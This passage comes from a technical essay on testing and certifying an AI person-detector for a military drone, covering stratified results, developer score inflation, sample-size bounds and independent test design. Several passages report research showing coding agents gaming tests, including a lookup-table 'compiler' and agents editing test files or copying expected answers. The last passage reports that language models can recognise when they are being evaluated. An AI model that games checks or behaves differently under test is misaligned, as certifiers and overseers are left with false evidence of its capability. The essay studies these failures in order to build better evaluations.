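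| S3: Do not climb into other aircraft | Bench | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Catastrophic | Everything; T3 has not run |
| S4: Keep a record of every abort | Bench | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Negligible | Behaviour in flight |
| H5: Abort if labels stop arriving | Bench | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Catastrophic | Behaviour in flight |

S3 has no failures because none of its tests were run, which a reader could miss if the table had a "Failed" column but no "Run" column. The counts also show how little evidence supports some of the results. S2's perfect record comes from one bench test. The drone's nine misses in 900 put it exactly on its limit for clear days. Judging how much confidence these results deserve requires statistical analysis, not just percentages.

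Each line should give the detection threshold as well as the model version and software build. Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend reporting both missed people and false alarms for each condition. In their tests, strong glare raised one model's false detections from 33 to 655, which a count of missed people would not show. False detections could cause the drone to abort deliveries.

A large system may have hundreds of requirements and a dozen strata, so the results can run to thousands of lines, and nobody will read them all with equal care. The most severe failures should come first, followed by severe items that nobody has tested. Routine passes can go in an appendix.

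### When an overall rate is useful

Sometimes the average is what people need to know. An older National Academies report on statistics in defence testing lists several possible aims for an operational test, including measuring typical performance, finding the most important flaws, and measuring performance in the most demanding scenario. A logistics officer who wants to know how many crates will arrive each month needs a measure of typical performance. An average weighted by expected use works well for this, because an extra delivery on a clear day can make up for one lost in snow.

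An overall pass rate is also a quick way to compare versions of a model on a fixed set of tests. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires developers and testers to share a test dataset so that they evaluate a model consistently. It also calls for a separate, independent dataset that may grow over time, and overall rates from before and after it grows are not comparable. Suppose a new model passes 970 of the drone's original 1,000 tests, up from 960, and 120 of 200 new tests in snow. Its overall rate is 91%, down from the old model's 96%, even though it did better on the original tests. A fair comparison would use only the original tests or run the old model on the new ones too.

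Even on a fixed test set, a steady overall score can hide large changes. Liezenga and colleagues retrained the RT-DETR R50 detector on civilian drone pictures and tested it on the same military frames before and after. They scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both missed and false detections.

| Frames | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.1 | 26.7 |
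| Filmed from the air | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| Filmed from the ground | 26.9 | 18.9 |

The overall score hardly changed, although the model became much better at one task and much worse at the other. The first overall score can be higher than both of its parts because average precision does not combine like a pass rate. The change may also be due to location rather than to the aerial or ground view, because all the aerial frames came from a site in France and all the ground frames from Norway.

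A sudden fall in the overall pass rate is a good reason to investigate, but a stable rate can also hide new failures. If the drone's next model passes 965 of the same 1,000 tests, up from 960, the update may have fixed five failures, or fixed 25 and introduced 20 new ones. The most useful addition to the new score is a list of the tests that the old model passed and the new one fails.

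## How tests chosen by the developer raise the score

The breakdown of F3's results assumed that all 1,000 approaches were sound tests and that the developer scored them honestly. A certifier usually cannot be sure of either. The developer decides which approaches to fly, which to discard, which run to report and what counts as a pass, and each decision can raise the score without improving the drone. Some developers do this deliberately, while others make each choice for a reason that seems good at the time, but the effect on the score can be the same.

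Two of the cases below, the Sergeant York gun and the Patriot missile, predate modern machine learning. The Air Force target-recognition tool, the chatbot leaderboard and the coding agents are AI cases.

### Testing only the conditions the developer foresaw

Developers can only test conditions that somebody has thought of, and they tend to think of the same conditions when they collect training data. The drone's dataset D2 had few pictures of people lying on snow. If the developer had also planned the snow trials for F4, the dummies would probably have stood upright, and nobody would have found the ten misses of dummies lying down. A dishonest developer who knew about the weakness would leave out the same approaches, and the test report would look identical to an honest developer's.

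Reporting each stratum separately does not help if the snow tests are themselves the easy ones.

A US Air Force experiment shows how narrow the foreseen conditions can be. Major General Daniel Simpson described it in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental target-recognition program did well when it looked for a single missile from an oblique angle. The Air Force then had it look for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and its performance fell sharply, according to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*. Military Times dates the experiment to 2021 and puts the program's accuracy in real conditions at about 25%.

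Military Times describes the 90% in the headline as the program's confidence in its own answers, not its score on the first test, so the score did not necessarily fall by 65 percentage points. Because the angle and the number of missiles changed together, it is impossible to tell which caused the poor performance. Still, a report that covered only the first set of conditions would have given no hint of the second result.

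### Sharing one misreading between design and test

Suppose the landing rule did not specify how far the landing zone extends. The developer's engineers take it to mean the marked pad. The supply troops also include the strip around the pad, where the rotors could hit someone. The engineers train the image model to ignore a soldier standing one metre off the pad. The developer's tester, who asked those engineers what the rule meant, expects the drone to land with the soldier there, so the test passes when it does.

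Running more tests would not reveal the mistake, because every test has the same wrong expected result. The trace matrix would also look complete. Developers usually make this mistake in good faith, although one who notices the ambiguity may prefer the cheaper reading and decide not to ask. A tester who worked from the requirement and talked to the troops could also misread it, but would be less likely to make the same mistake.

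### Tuning against the test set

Each time a developer adjusts a model in response to a test result, the model becomes slightly better suited to that test. For example, an engineer might lower the drone's threshold for a "person" label from 0.50 to 0.47 because this corrects three misses in the test pictures. The change may help everywhere or only on those pictures, and running the same test again cannot show which. After dozens of such changes, the test set has become what machine learning calls "validation data", which is data used to tune a model. A developer acting in bad faith could also train the model on the test pictures.

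Training on material that merely resembles the test can also raise a model's score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They trained versions of a model with the same training budget but different shares of Arena data. Increasing the share from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test set of Arena-style questions. Gains on other tasks were limited.

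Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and revise software, show a similar effect when they can see the tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. Each task had a written specification and two sets of tests:

- **Visible tests**, about 59 per task on average, checked one feature at a time. The agents could run them repeatedly and revise the code.
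- **Hidden tests**, about 93 per task, checked the same features in combination, as a real user would need them. The specification already required these combinations.

Almost every agent came close to a perfect score on the visible tests. The agent Claude Code scored about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on how the researchers had it search for solutions. The largest gaps were in large programs. For each tenfold increase in program size, the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points, although size was only a rough predictor. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so newer agents may well do better.

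In one extreme case, an agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues treat the whole gap as a measure of such "reward hacking", in which an agent scores well without doing the job. That seems too broad, because an agent that built each feature properly but failed to connect them would show the same gap, and combinations are harder than single features. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how reward hacking emerges in training, cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of it.

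Some of the gaming is unmistakable, though. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in which they could easily copy the expected answers or edit the test files, and saw both Codex and Claude Code cheat explicitly. A language model that judged the solutions was very good at spotting clear cases, and hidden tests did little to improve detection. The two studies had different aims. Inspecting the code may be the better way to detect cheating, but hidden tests show whether the program works, which a certifier needs to know even if the agent did not cheat.

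The drone's abort code has the same weakness. A programmer or agent working only to pass T2, which covers resuming a descent, and T3, which covers a helicopter overhead, might never consider both events together. The drone could then hover correctly, lose track of its 10-second timer and descend onto the person once the helicopter had left.

### Dropping tests after seeing the results

To improve on F4's 12 misses in 200 approaches, the developer might argue that a motionless dummy does not look enough like a person and discard as invalid the 10 misses with a dummy lying on snow. That would leave 2 misses in 190 approaches, or 1.1%, which is just over the limit. Discarding one more miss would bring the drone within the limit.

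The argument has some merit, since dummies may be harder to recognise than people, but it applies equally to the approaches in which the drone detected a dummy. A team that looks for flaws in the test only when the drone fails will find flaws only in failed tests, even if its members are honest. The certifier can ask whether the developer would have thrown out the same approach if the drone had detected the dummy. If dummies are unsuitable, the team should repeat all the affected approaches with a better target, because the operating domain includes people in any posture.

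### Reporting the best of several runs

Chance also makes results vary, and a developer who reports only the best result turns that variation into a higher score. Suppose a model has a true pass rate of 90%. The developer evaluates it on ten separate sets of 400 tests and reports only the best set. The expected result follows in four steps:

1. On average, the model passes 400 × 0.90 = 360 tests in each set.
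2. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the pass rate varies by chance, is √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.
3. With 400 tests in a set, the pass rates roughly follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that one set scores below *x*, the chance that all ten do is *F*(*x*)¹⁰. For a normal distribution, this puts the highest of ten results about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average.
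4. The expected best result is therefore 90% + (1.54 × 1.5) = 92.3%.

The model has not improved, and a new set of tests would again give about 90% on average. The effect is much larger with smaller sets. If each set had only 40 tests, the number F3 had in dust or snow, the best score from ten sets would average almost 97%. Selection therefore inflates scores most in the rare conditions for which programmes have the fewest tests.

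The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, both within each set and between sets. If the ten sets share pictures, or testers run them all in one snowstorm, their scores tend to be high or low together. The best set's score is then closer to the others, but all ten could be too high. In the extreme case, running the drone's image model ten times on the same pictures gives the same result each time, so there is no better result to select. If the sets are independent, the developer can avoid inflating the score through selection by reporting all 4,000 tests together.

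On Chatbot Arena, some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. To measure the effect, they submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference could easily be chance, yet four other models ranked between the two copies.

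They also submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. Part of that difference may be real. Picking the better version is sensible engineering, but the score used to pick it is then biased upward, so the chosen version needs a fresh test. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they had submitted their own models to the leaderboard, which gives them an interest in the dispute but does not affect the arithmetic.

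Versions of one model are rarely independent tries, because they tend to fail on the same questions. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how large a model's lead must be to be statistically significant. In their scenarios, 27 related versions required the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly the related versions' scores were correlated.

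Outsiders seldom know how many versions a company tried, so Yang and Chen ask how many unreported versions would make a published lead statistically insignificant. One lead on the Open LLM Leaderboard, another public ranking, would not be significant if the company had tried just three versions. But 391 of the 394 leads they checked between neighbouring models were too small to be significant even if there were no unreported versions. A certifier should therefore check whether a margin is larger than chance variation before asking how many runs the developer left out.

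### Scoring one's own doubtful cases

In the drone's trials, testers can determine most results from surveyed positions and flight logs. In combat, people may have to infer the result afterwards. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army fired Patriot missiles at Iraqi Scud missiles, and estimates of how often the Patriots succeeded varied enormously.

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (April 1992) found that the two main documents behind the Patriot project manager's claim of a 70% success rate did not support it. A second GAO report that September explained that nobody could say precisely how well Patriot had performed because the Army had not collected performance data. An outside professor had concluded from television videos that Patriot destroyed no Scud warheads.

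| Who judged | Evidence | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot project manager | Programme documents | Success against 70% of Scuds |
| GAO | Strong evidence, such as disabled Scuds with Patriot fragments in them | About 9% |
| GAO | The same, plus weaker evidence such as radar tracks showing a close approach | About 25% |
| Outside professor | 140 television videos | No warheads destroyed |

GAO's figures give the share of cases with evidence of a kill, not the true success rate, because a Patriot could have destroyed a Scud without leaving evidence. The professor's figure is no more reliable, because experts told GAO (1992) that the videos were not a reliable way to count hits and misses. The Army's scoring team included officials from the Patriot programme office, who had a stake in the result, but they could have reached a high figure honestly. Some Scuds broke up in flight and landed as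 duds even though no Patriot had engaged them, so anyone who counted duds as Patriot successes would have credited the Patriot with some of the Scud's own failures.

A few doubtful cases can decide whether the drone meets its limit. Suppose it makes 100 night approaches. One is a clear miss, and in three others the camera recording and the flight log give conflicting evidence about whether the abort came in time. If the developer scores all three as passes, the miss rate is 1% and the drone meets its limit. If all three are misses, the rate is 4%. The test report should give both figures until someone without a stake in the result has examined the recordings.

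### The Sergeant York gun

In the early 1980s, the US Army tried to buy the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun also known as DIVAD, quickly. GAO later described the Army's plan as combining a short development and operational test with minimal government management and restricted access to the contractors. The access restrictions were meant to protect commercial secrets while two companies competed.

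In January 1983, GAO reported that the Army had abandoned its planned reliability tests because the prototype gun delivered for them was unacceptable. Instead, the prime contractor and the Army's project manager were jointly directing some reliability tests. Army agencies independent of the project manager would normally have tested the gun. In September 1984, GAO found that the Army's data sheets had left out some information about the tests' limitations. In 1985, GAO reported that the programme had begun production with little information on the gun's reliability.

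The contract added to the pressure by giving the Army options to buy more guns at fixed prices. GAO's *Sergeant York* concluded that these options pushed decision-makers to continue on schedule despite technical difficulties. The Army would have lost a good price as well as time if a test had gone poorly.

Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger eventually ordered tests in battlefield conditions, at a cost of $54 million. A new independent watchdog office, created by Congress, monitored them. Its director, John Krings, found that the gun "was not operationally effective", Time magazine reported. By then the department had paid $1.8 billion for 65 guns. Weinberger cancelled the programme in August 1985 and, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985), turned down an Army request for another $417.5 million to buy 117 more.

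Even the later tests had faults. The gun fired at drones, and Krings wrote that the limitations of these live-fire tests "were and still are significant", according to an earlier Los Angeles Times report (1985). If the drones were easier targets than Soviet aircraft, the gun's failure is stronger evidence against it. Defense Media Network recounts that a congressman also accused the Army of faking some tests, including some in which the drones carried radar reflectors. That remains an allegation. Depending on its size, a reflector can make a small drone look like a full-sized aircraft on radar, which is fair, or make it unrealistically easy to find.

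The case is stronger evidence about the timing of independent testing, because the department had already paid for 65 guns when the independent verdict came. It does not show how much contractor testing inflated a particular score.

### The case for developer testing

Developer testing is still useful. The drone's developer knows that converting the model to run on the flight computer can weaken faint detections, which lens suffers from glare, and which function came from an older parcel drone. An outside tester might need months to learn as much. Developers can also test every day, while an independent team may have the drone for only a few weeks.

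Early tests exist to find faults, so a low pass rate can be a sign of good testing. Suppose one developer flies 100 approaches over people in white clothing on snow at dusk, and the drone detects the people on 70 of them. Another flies 100 approaches on clear days, and the drone detects the people on 99. The first developer scores worse but learns far more about how the drone could kill someone. If the programme office punishes that developer for the 70%, the developer will probably choose easier tests for the next round.

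In late 2025, Anduril, an American company that makes military drones, accused its critics of choosing a few test failures and leaving out the context. Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* had reported that two of the company's Altius drones crashed in tests in a single month, one after falling 8,000 feet. In a statement that Chomsky quotes at length in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company acknowledged that "we do fail … a lot" and said that more than 200 engineers at six sites carry out thousands of tests a year. In one Altius trial, it said, routine checks found a software fault that made a launch tube recoil dangerously. The team paused the demonstration and corrected the fault, and Altius flew two days later.

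Anduril is right that selecting failures misleads just as selecting successes does. Readers can learn little about a drone's reliability from two crashes without knowing the number of flights, or from the "thousands" of tests in Anduril's reply without knowing how many failed. Anduril also said that units with its Ghost X drone performed "300 percent more effectively" against an opposing force than units without it, but nobody can check that figure without knowing how the company defined effectiveness.

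*The Arsenal Isn't Ready Yet*, from the defence industry newsletter Defense Tech Signals, accepts that test failures are part of development, but objects to a company advertising a system as ready for battle and then excusing its failures as those of a prototype. For a certifier, a crash during development is a reason to look for the fault, but a crash of the version submitted for certification is evidence against approving it.

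Disclosure of test results also matters. When one of Anduril's rocket motors exploded during a test in June 2026, the company called the explosion routine but confirmed it only after the magazine WIRED asked, according to The Next Web's *A rocket motor blew up at Anduril's Mississippi test site* (2026). Explosions may well be routine in rocket testing, but a certifier can only take them into account if the developer reports them.

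Favourable test results also need scrutiny. In September 2026, OECD's *AI-Enabled Altius-600M Drones Demonstrate Precision in Taiwan Military Tests, Prompting Chinese Sanctions* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, reported that Altius drones had hit their targets 100% of the time in live-fire tests, but it did not give the number of shots. A drone with a 70% hit rate has about a one in three chance of hitting with all of its first three shots.

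### What developer results can support

Failures are usually the most credible part of a developer's report, because the developer has little reason to invent them. F3's 22 misses in 40 approaches would be enough to justify refusing approval for dust or snow, with no further testing needed. Developer results can also show where independent testers should look first, and whether a repair worked on the cases that prompted it.

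For hand-written code, a pass reported by the developer can be good evidence, because a government engineer can verify it within minutes by installing the same build on a bench computer and rerunning T1. The engineer must still check that T1 tests what the requirement specifies.

A low miss rate for the image model is harder to accept. It describes the approaches in the report, and it supports a claim about landings at real outposts only if the certifier can see how those approaches came to be there. The developer should supply:

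- the test plan, with a date earlier than the first flight;
- every run, including those that the team abandoned or repeated;
- every excluded test, with its result and the reason for excluding it;
- the number of model versions and settings that the team tried on the same test set;
- the doubtful cases, scored both as passes and as misses.

Without these records, the certifier cannot correct the score by subtracting a few points. The certifier can calculate how much the best of ten runs overstates performance only by knowing that there were ten runs, and the score may even be too low if the developer concentrated on hard cases.

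Full records would expose dropped tests, repeated runs and generous scoring, but not a condition that nobody foresaw or a misreading that the designers and testers shared, because the developer would not know there was anything to disclose. To find these problems, other people have to work from the requirement and use test cases that the developer has never seen.

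## Designing an independent test

After F4 failed in dust or snow, the developer collected more pictures of people lying down, retrained the image model and delivered a new flight model, F5. An independent test team now has to find out whether F5 meets the landing rule. The team works in this order, and completes the first five steps before anyone sees a result:

1. Fix the claim. With F5 and build 14 of the software installed, the drone misses the person on at most 1% of approaches in each stratum. If the developer changes the model or the build during the test, the count starts again.
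2. Divide the operating domain into strata. The team keeps the three in the landing rule and again counts snowy nights under dust or snow.
3. Set the number of approaches in each stratum, and the number of misses with which the drone can still pass.
4. Obtain the test cases and keep them from the developer.
5. Fix the scoring and exclusion rules.
6. Fly the planned approaches, without stopping early because the results look good.
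7. Report each stratum separately, with the misses, the exclusions and the highest miss rate that the results leave plausible.

Step 5 prevents the team from discarding awkward results, as a developer might. For example, the plan might exclude an approach if the wind exceeds the drone's limit or blows the dummy over before the descent. Someone who has seen the wind reading and the dummy's position, but not whether the drone aborted, decides whether to exclude the approach, and the team repeats any excluded approach. If the recordings leave it unclear whether an abort came in time, the approach counts as a miss. This rule may make the drone look slightly worse than it is, which gives the developer a good reason to install better recording equipment.

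### Four datasets and a trusted agent

The Department of Defense's manual on operational and live-fire testing of AI, DoDM 5000.101, divides a programme's data into four sets.

| Dataset | Purpose | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model | Developer, with access for the testers |
| Validation | Tune the model during development | Developer, with access for the testers |
| Test | Assess the model once training is complete | Developer and testers |
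| Independent test | Assess how the model will perform in operations | Testers only |

The independent test set must share no instances with the other three. It must represent real operations, draw on existing military scenarios, and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs, such as mud on the drone's lens. It must also include both conditions like those in the training data and new ones. The data can be real, synthetic or both.

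The developer doesn't get access to the test data, but the testers need the developer's training data to check that the two sets don't overlap. The manual therefore makes the programme manager responsible for giving the testers access, and has the test organisations help write that access into the contract.

The manual also requires the programme manager to work with the operational and live-fire test organisations to establish a "trusted agent". The agent helps build and maintain the test datasets, and works with those organisations to choose and withhold the data for independent testing. The manual doesn't define the term in its glossary or specify who may employ the agent. A company that labels pictures for the drone's developer would be a poor choice, even if it promised to keep the two jobs separate.

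The manual also uses the term "test datasets" loosely. In one paragraph, developers and testers share these datasets, while in another the test organisations withhold them for independent testing. The second paragraph presumably means the independent test set, but a contract should state this explicitly.

DoDM 5000.101 excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The department intends to update the manual when test procedures for them mature. The manual covers the drone's image model because it learned from labelled pictures, but would not cover a language model that read the scene and advised whether to land.

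The manual was still in force in July 2026. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, showed it with its original date of 9 December 2024 and no recorded changes. The department planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of the year, so a contract should cite the manual by date.

### Getting data the developer has not seen

The developer's own dataset is the cheapest source of test data. According to the Department of Defense's AI guidebook, developers typically set aside 10% to 30% of a dataset for testing and can reserve part of this for outside testers. The guidebook advises checking that the parts are statistically similar.

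That similarity is a problem for an independent test. Dataset D2 had 2,000 pictures of people on snowy ground, of whom 35 were lying down. A random fifth of those pictures would contain about seven people lying down, so F4 could have missed all seven and still scored over 98%. Testing on pictures set aside this way can show whether the model learned what was in the collection, but not whether the collection resembles the outposts.

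"No common instance" is also a weak condition. Two video frames taken a tenth of a second apart are different instances, but they are so similar that one barely tests a model trained on the other. The team should therefore separate the data by flight, place and date, and use different dummies and clothing. It should fly the drone at sites where the developer has never filmed. The developer may know the requirement and the operating domain, but not where the dummies will lie or what they will wear.

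### How many approaches each stratum needs

Let *p* be the drone's true miss rate in one stratum. If the approaches are independent, the chance of *n* approaches without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a perfect run, the team asks how high *p* could be before such a result became improbable, meaning a chance below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the upper 95% bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

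This is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Forty approaches in dust or snow without a miss leave a bound of 7.2%, so the drone could still miss one person in 14.

To support the 1% limit, the team needs 0.99ⁿ to be no more than 0.05. The smallest *n* that achieves this is 299. If the plan allows one miss, the chance of exactly one miss has to be added:

0.99ⁿ + *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

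This requires 473 approaches.

Three strata of 299 approaches each total 897, fewer than the 1,000 the developer flew with F3, mostly on clear days. Even the clear-day results did not support the limit, because nine misses in 900 approaches leave an upper bound of about 1.7% on the miss rate.

Drug safety has the same problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that when a side effect has not appeared in a trial, regulators take 3/*n* as the upper limit of its risk, and that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as an age group, using the number of patients in that subgroup. The rule applies to a stratum in the same way, using the number of approaches in that stratum. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* prefers the exact formula because it works for other confidence levels. To meet the 1% limit with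 no misses, a test needs 230 approaches for 90% confidence and 459 for 99%.

"95% confidence" means that a drone just over the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the drone meets the limit. Because the drone must pass in all three strata, one that is over the limit in any stratum also has at most a 5% chance of passing overall.

The test can also fail a good drone, and often does if the plan allows no misses. The table shows the chance of passing in one stratum.

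| Approaches | Misses allowed | True miss rate 1% | True miss rate 0.5% | True miss rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 39% | 97% |

A drone with a miss rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, has only a 41% chance of passing all three strata with 299 approaches in each. With 473 in each, the chance rises to 77%, but the test needs 522 more approaches in total. A programme that expects its drone to be only slightly better than the limit should plan for a much larger test or improve the drone first.

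The team has to choose a row before flying. Suppose it plans 299 approaches, sees one miss and then decides to continue to 473. A drone with a true miss rate of 1% now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Each further extension raises it again. Some statistical designs allow extensions, but they require more trials, and the team has to set the rules for extending before the test starts.

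### Pictures from one flight

These formulas assume independent approaches, and pictures from one flight are far from independent. Survey statisticians estimate how much evidence is lost with a simple formula:

effective sample = *N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

*N* is the number of pictures, *m* is the number from each flight, and *ρ* measures how alike the results from one flight are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

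Suppose a team has 3,000 pictures, 100 from each of 30 flights, and the model finds the person in all of them. If *ρ* is 0.5, the effective sample is 3,000 ÷ 50.5, or about 59. The upper bound on the miss rate per picture is then about 5%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent pictures. If *ρ* is 1, the effective sample is only 30.

Counting whole approaches helps but doesn't remove the problem. If the team flies 300 approaches in snow, 30 a day for ten days, a *ρ* of only 0.1 makes them worth about 77 independent approaches, and a perfect record leaves a bound of 3.8%. Flying five a day for 60 days raises the effective sample to 214 and lowers the bound to 1.4%. The formula was made for estimating averages, so its use here is approximate, but it shows why the team should pay for more days and places before more approaches on the same day.

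If the drone never misses, every result is the same and the team cannot estimate *ρ*, which describes how misses cluster. It could instead check whether the model's "person" scores vary less within a day than between days. If it has no such data, the cautious choice is to count each day as one result.

### Covering combinations of conditions

Combinatorial testing is used to find failures that occur only when certain conditions combine. For example, a drone may detect people lying down and people on snow, yet miss a person lying on snow. DoDM 5000.101 lists combinatorial testing among the methods testers should use, and defines its aim as testing all possible interactions of a system's inputs. The number of combinations grows so fast as conditions are added that testers usually test only every pair of conditions, or every group of three.

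Take four conditions: surroundings (clear, dust or snow), light (day or night), posture (standing or lying) and clothing (dark or white). They have 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, but six approaches are enough to include every pair:

| Approach | Surroundings | Light | Posture | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Day | Standing | Dark |
| 2 | Clear | Night | Lying | White |
| 3 | Dust | Day | Standing | White |
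| 4 | Dust | Night | Lying | Dark |
| 5 | Snow | Day | Lying | Dark |
| 6 | Snow | Night | Standing | White |

The six approaches cover all 30 pairs of values from different columns. For example, lying and snow appear together in approach 5, and white and snow in approach 6. But no approach has a person in white clothing lying on snow, which is probably the hardest case for the camera. The six approaches cover only 24 of the 44 possible groups of three, and covering all 44 takes 12 approaches.

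Coverage measures how varied the tests are, so if the drone passes all 12, the team knows that it can succeed once in each situation but knows almost nothing about whether its miss rate is 1% or 10%. The two methods work best together. The team can use the combinations to plan the 299 approaches in dust or snow, so that every group of three occurs many times. It can then choose the remaining details, such as the dummy's exact position, at random.

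The bound then applies to the mix the team flew. If half the dummies lie down and only a tenth of the people at real outposts do, the test is harder than actual use in that respect. This is a sensible choice for a safety requirement, provided the report gives the mix.

### Distance from the training data

DoDM 5000.101 suggests two further measures of whether a test is adequate: how much the test data differ from the training data, and how closely they match the operational environment. The manual leaves the calculations to the testers.

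For conditions that people can count, a simple measure of the distance between two datasets is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares. In D2, 1.75% of people on snowy ground were lying down and 98.25% were not. If half of those in a test set are lying down, the distance for posture is (0.4825 + 0.4825) ÷ 2, or about 0.48, where 0 means the same mix and 1 means no overlap. Making this comparison between D2 and the mix expected at the outposts could have exposed the missing pictures before F4 flew.

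A table of picture attributes won't record every difference, such as the texture of old snow. To compare pictures on these differences, testers can use a neural network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. They then measure how far each test picture's list is from the closest one in the training data. A distance close to zero suggests that the test picture is a near-copy, and testers should remove it. If the model misses more often as the distance grows, it probably depends on familiar scenes. The network should not be the model under test, because a model that can't detect a person in white on snow may give that picture almost the same list as a picture of empty snow.

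The test data should resemble real operations, and differ from the training data only where those operations do. Distance from the training data doesn't by itself make a test better. For example, underwater pictures would be very far from D2 but useless for testing a landing.

Synthetic pictures need a similar check. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends principal components analysis, which finds the main ways the items in a dataset vary. If real and synthetic snow scenes vary in very different ways, the generator probably has a flaw, and good results on its pictures may not carry over to real snow.

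### Looking for the worst case

Even a well-planned sample leaves gaps between the tested conditions. The guidebook warns that conventional experimental designs assume smooth behaviour in those gaps, so they tend to overestimate how predictable a trained model is and miss its worst failures. It adds that covering arrays, the technical name for tables like the one with six approaches, may not be enough either.

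The test team can search for failures by using each result to choose the next test. In a simulator, it might start with a dummy that the model barely detects, then lower the sun, add drifting snow and bend an arm, keeping each change that reduces the "person" score. After a few hundred steps, it may find a scene in which the model no longer detects the dummy. Tools that automate such searches need a simulator accredited for the purpose. The team should also recreate the worst scenes in flight, since the simulator itself may have caused the failure.

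Results from a search for hard scenes must not be counted in the miss rate. The team chose those scenes because they were hard, so 20 failures in 50 of them would not mean a 40% miss rate at the outposts. The search results go to the safety engineers as a list of hazards. A random sample may support a 1% limit on the miss rate while the search finds a scene on which the system fails every time, and both findings can be correct.

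### Failures too rare to test for

The number of trials needed is roughly inversely proportional to the highest miss rate the programme will accept. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 approaches with no misses, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million.

Civil aviation's usual target for a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion flight hours. If failures occur at a constant rate *λ* per hour, the chance of none in *t* hours is e^(−*λt*). At a rate of one in a billion, that chance falls to 5% after about three billion hours, or roughly 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 342 years to complete that many hours without a failure.

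In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) used this kind of calculation to argue that no programme can establish such rates by testing. They also considered running several independently written programs and taking a vote to get around this limit. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together very rarely if their failures were independent. But showing that the failures are independent takes as much testing as measuring the combined rate directly.

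Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if a system has run for *t* hours without failure, and there is no other evidence about it, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failure is about *t* ÷ (*t* + *s*). A perfect record of 1,000 hours therefore gives only an even chance of another 1,000. A much stronger claim requires strong evidence of another kind, such as a proof about the design or long experience with very similar systems, both of which are scarce for trained image models.

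The drone's 1% limit is loose enough to test because the rest of the safety argument relies on people seldom being in the landing zone. A team would struggle to measure the combined risk by flying if it were, say, one descent onto an undetected person in 100,000 approaches. The team can measure the miss rate and how often someone is in the zone separately, but multiplying them gives the combined risk only if they are unrelated. They may not be, since soldiers may clear the zone when it snows, which is when the detector performs worst. The team should therefore estimate both rates for each stratum.

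### How a test wears out

An independent test is most informative the first time it is used. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true miss rate of 1.5%, for a test of 299 recorded approaches with no misses allowed. Each version has about a 1.1% chance of passing. If the versions' results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 20%. The real figure is likely to be lower because related versions tend to miss the same people, but the developer can also learn from each score, which can raise it. Testers can slow this learning by limiting the number of submissions and reporting only a pass or fail for each stratum.

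That conflicts with the developer's need to know what went wrong. The recordings of F4's flight trial are not in the training data, but they have already influenced F5. They can still show whether the repair worked, but the team needs new approaches to show whether F5 meets the limit. Likewise, when testers explain any failure to a developer, they should move that test case to the shared test set and replace it.

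Data can also leak without anyone trying to cheat. A range contractor may sell footage from the same exercise to both sides, or a tester may post a picture online that ends up in a public training set. File fingerprints catch exact copies but not resized or cropped ones, so testers also need the nearest-neighbour search. If they find a leaked case, they should report the results with and without it.

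Language models may also recognise that they are being tested, even when they have never seen the test before. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models at the time, ranked a random test item as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time, against 92% for the human baseline. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but if it does, keeping the test data secret won't help, because the model can recognise the test from the style of the question. Testers can build cases from records of real use and compare the results with the model's behaviour in service.

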